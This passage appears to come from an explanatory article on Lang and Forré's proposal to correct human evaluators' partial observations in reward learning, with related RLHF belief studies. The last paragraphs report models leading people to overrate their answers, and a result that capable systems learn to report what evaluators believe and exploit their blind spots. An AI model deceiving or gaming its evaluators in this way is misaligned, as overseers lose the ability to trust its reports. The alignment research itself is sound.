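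A richer model covers more evaluators but is harder to make complete, so a designer can't simply include every possibility they can think of. Lang and Forré illustrate this with a hand that presses a button on a grid of four squares. The evaluator watches from below, so some positions look the same as their mirror images. Only pressing the button should earn reward, and the evaluator doesn't care whether the scene is mirrored. A model that distinguishes all the positions but gives mirror images equal rewards is complete. Without the rule about mirror images, it still covers the evaluator's model but is no longer complete. It would then allow an extra reward for pressing in one position and an equal penalty in its mirror image, which cancel out in the evaluator's scores.

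The guarantee also applies only when the model fully covers the evaluator's. Lang and Forré don't prove that a model that nearly covers it will give nearly correct values, and they leave that to future work. They also assume that value is a weighted sum of features. The two-feature model of the dinners would fail for someone who only likes matching plates, since neither feature represents whether the plates match.

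### Can an AI system supply the model?

Lang and Forré propose building a covering model from a *foundation model*, a large AI system trained on broad data, like those behind chatbots. λ̂ would be the system's internal activity as it processes a full record of some behaviour. For ε̂, they suggest showing the same system only what the evaluator saw, instructing it to think like a typical evaluator, or using an earlier, less capable version of it. The designer would find weights on ε̂ that reproduce the evaluators' scores, then apply those weights to λ̂ to estimate the true values.

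There is evidence that foundation models represent many human concepts in a form that weighted sums can recover, which makes λ̂ plausible. The most speculative part, according to Lang and Forré, is getting ε̂ to share the evaluators' blind spots. Telling the system to think like an evaluator may change what it writes without changing its internal activity, so ε̂ could still contain a flaw that no evaluator noticed. Evaluators also often choose between two pieces of behaviour instead of scoring them, and the guarantee generally doesn't hold for a foundation model trained on such choices.

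Lang and Forré report no experiments. They suggest starting with simulated evaluators whose beliefs are known, so that researchers can check the inferred values against the true ones. A test with people would need tasks where researchers know the right answer and the evaluators sometimes don't. Lang and Forré cite 2024 work by Wen and colleagues in which language models led people with limited time or expertise to overrate the models' answers and programs. Researchers could use the same kind of task to test whether a covering model corrects those ratings.

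Evaluators' beliefs about what a system can do also affect their judgements. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) studies reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard method of training AI systems on people's preferences. An evaluator may prefer a risky route because they wrongly expect the system to follow it perfectly after training. In an experiment, changing participants' beliefs about an agent's capabilities significantly changed which behaviour they preferred. A designer could therefore sometimes correct people's beliefs instead of modelling their mistakes. Milli and Dragan similarly suggest making robots that learn from people easier to teach.

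A theoretical result suggests that ignoring evaluators' mistakes becomes riskier as systems become more capable. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that if an evaluator makes mistakes in training that a system can learn to predict, then any sufficiently capable system, in a sense the paper defines, will report what the evaluator would believe instead of the truth. In the dinner example, such a system would learn to report dinner C as two good plates. A belief model also relies on predicting the evaluator's mistakes, but it uses the predictions to correct the scores. If it misses a blind spot, the resulting mistake stays in the corrected scores, and a capable system could still learn to exploit it.
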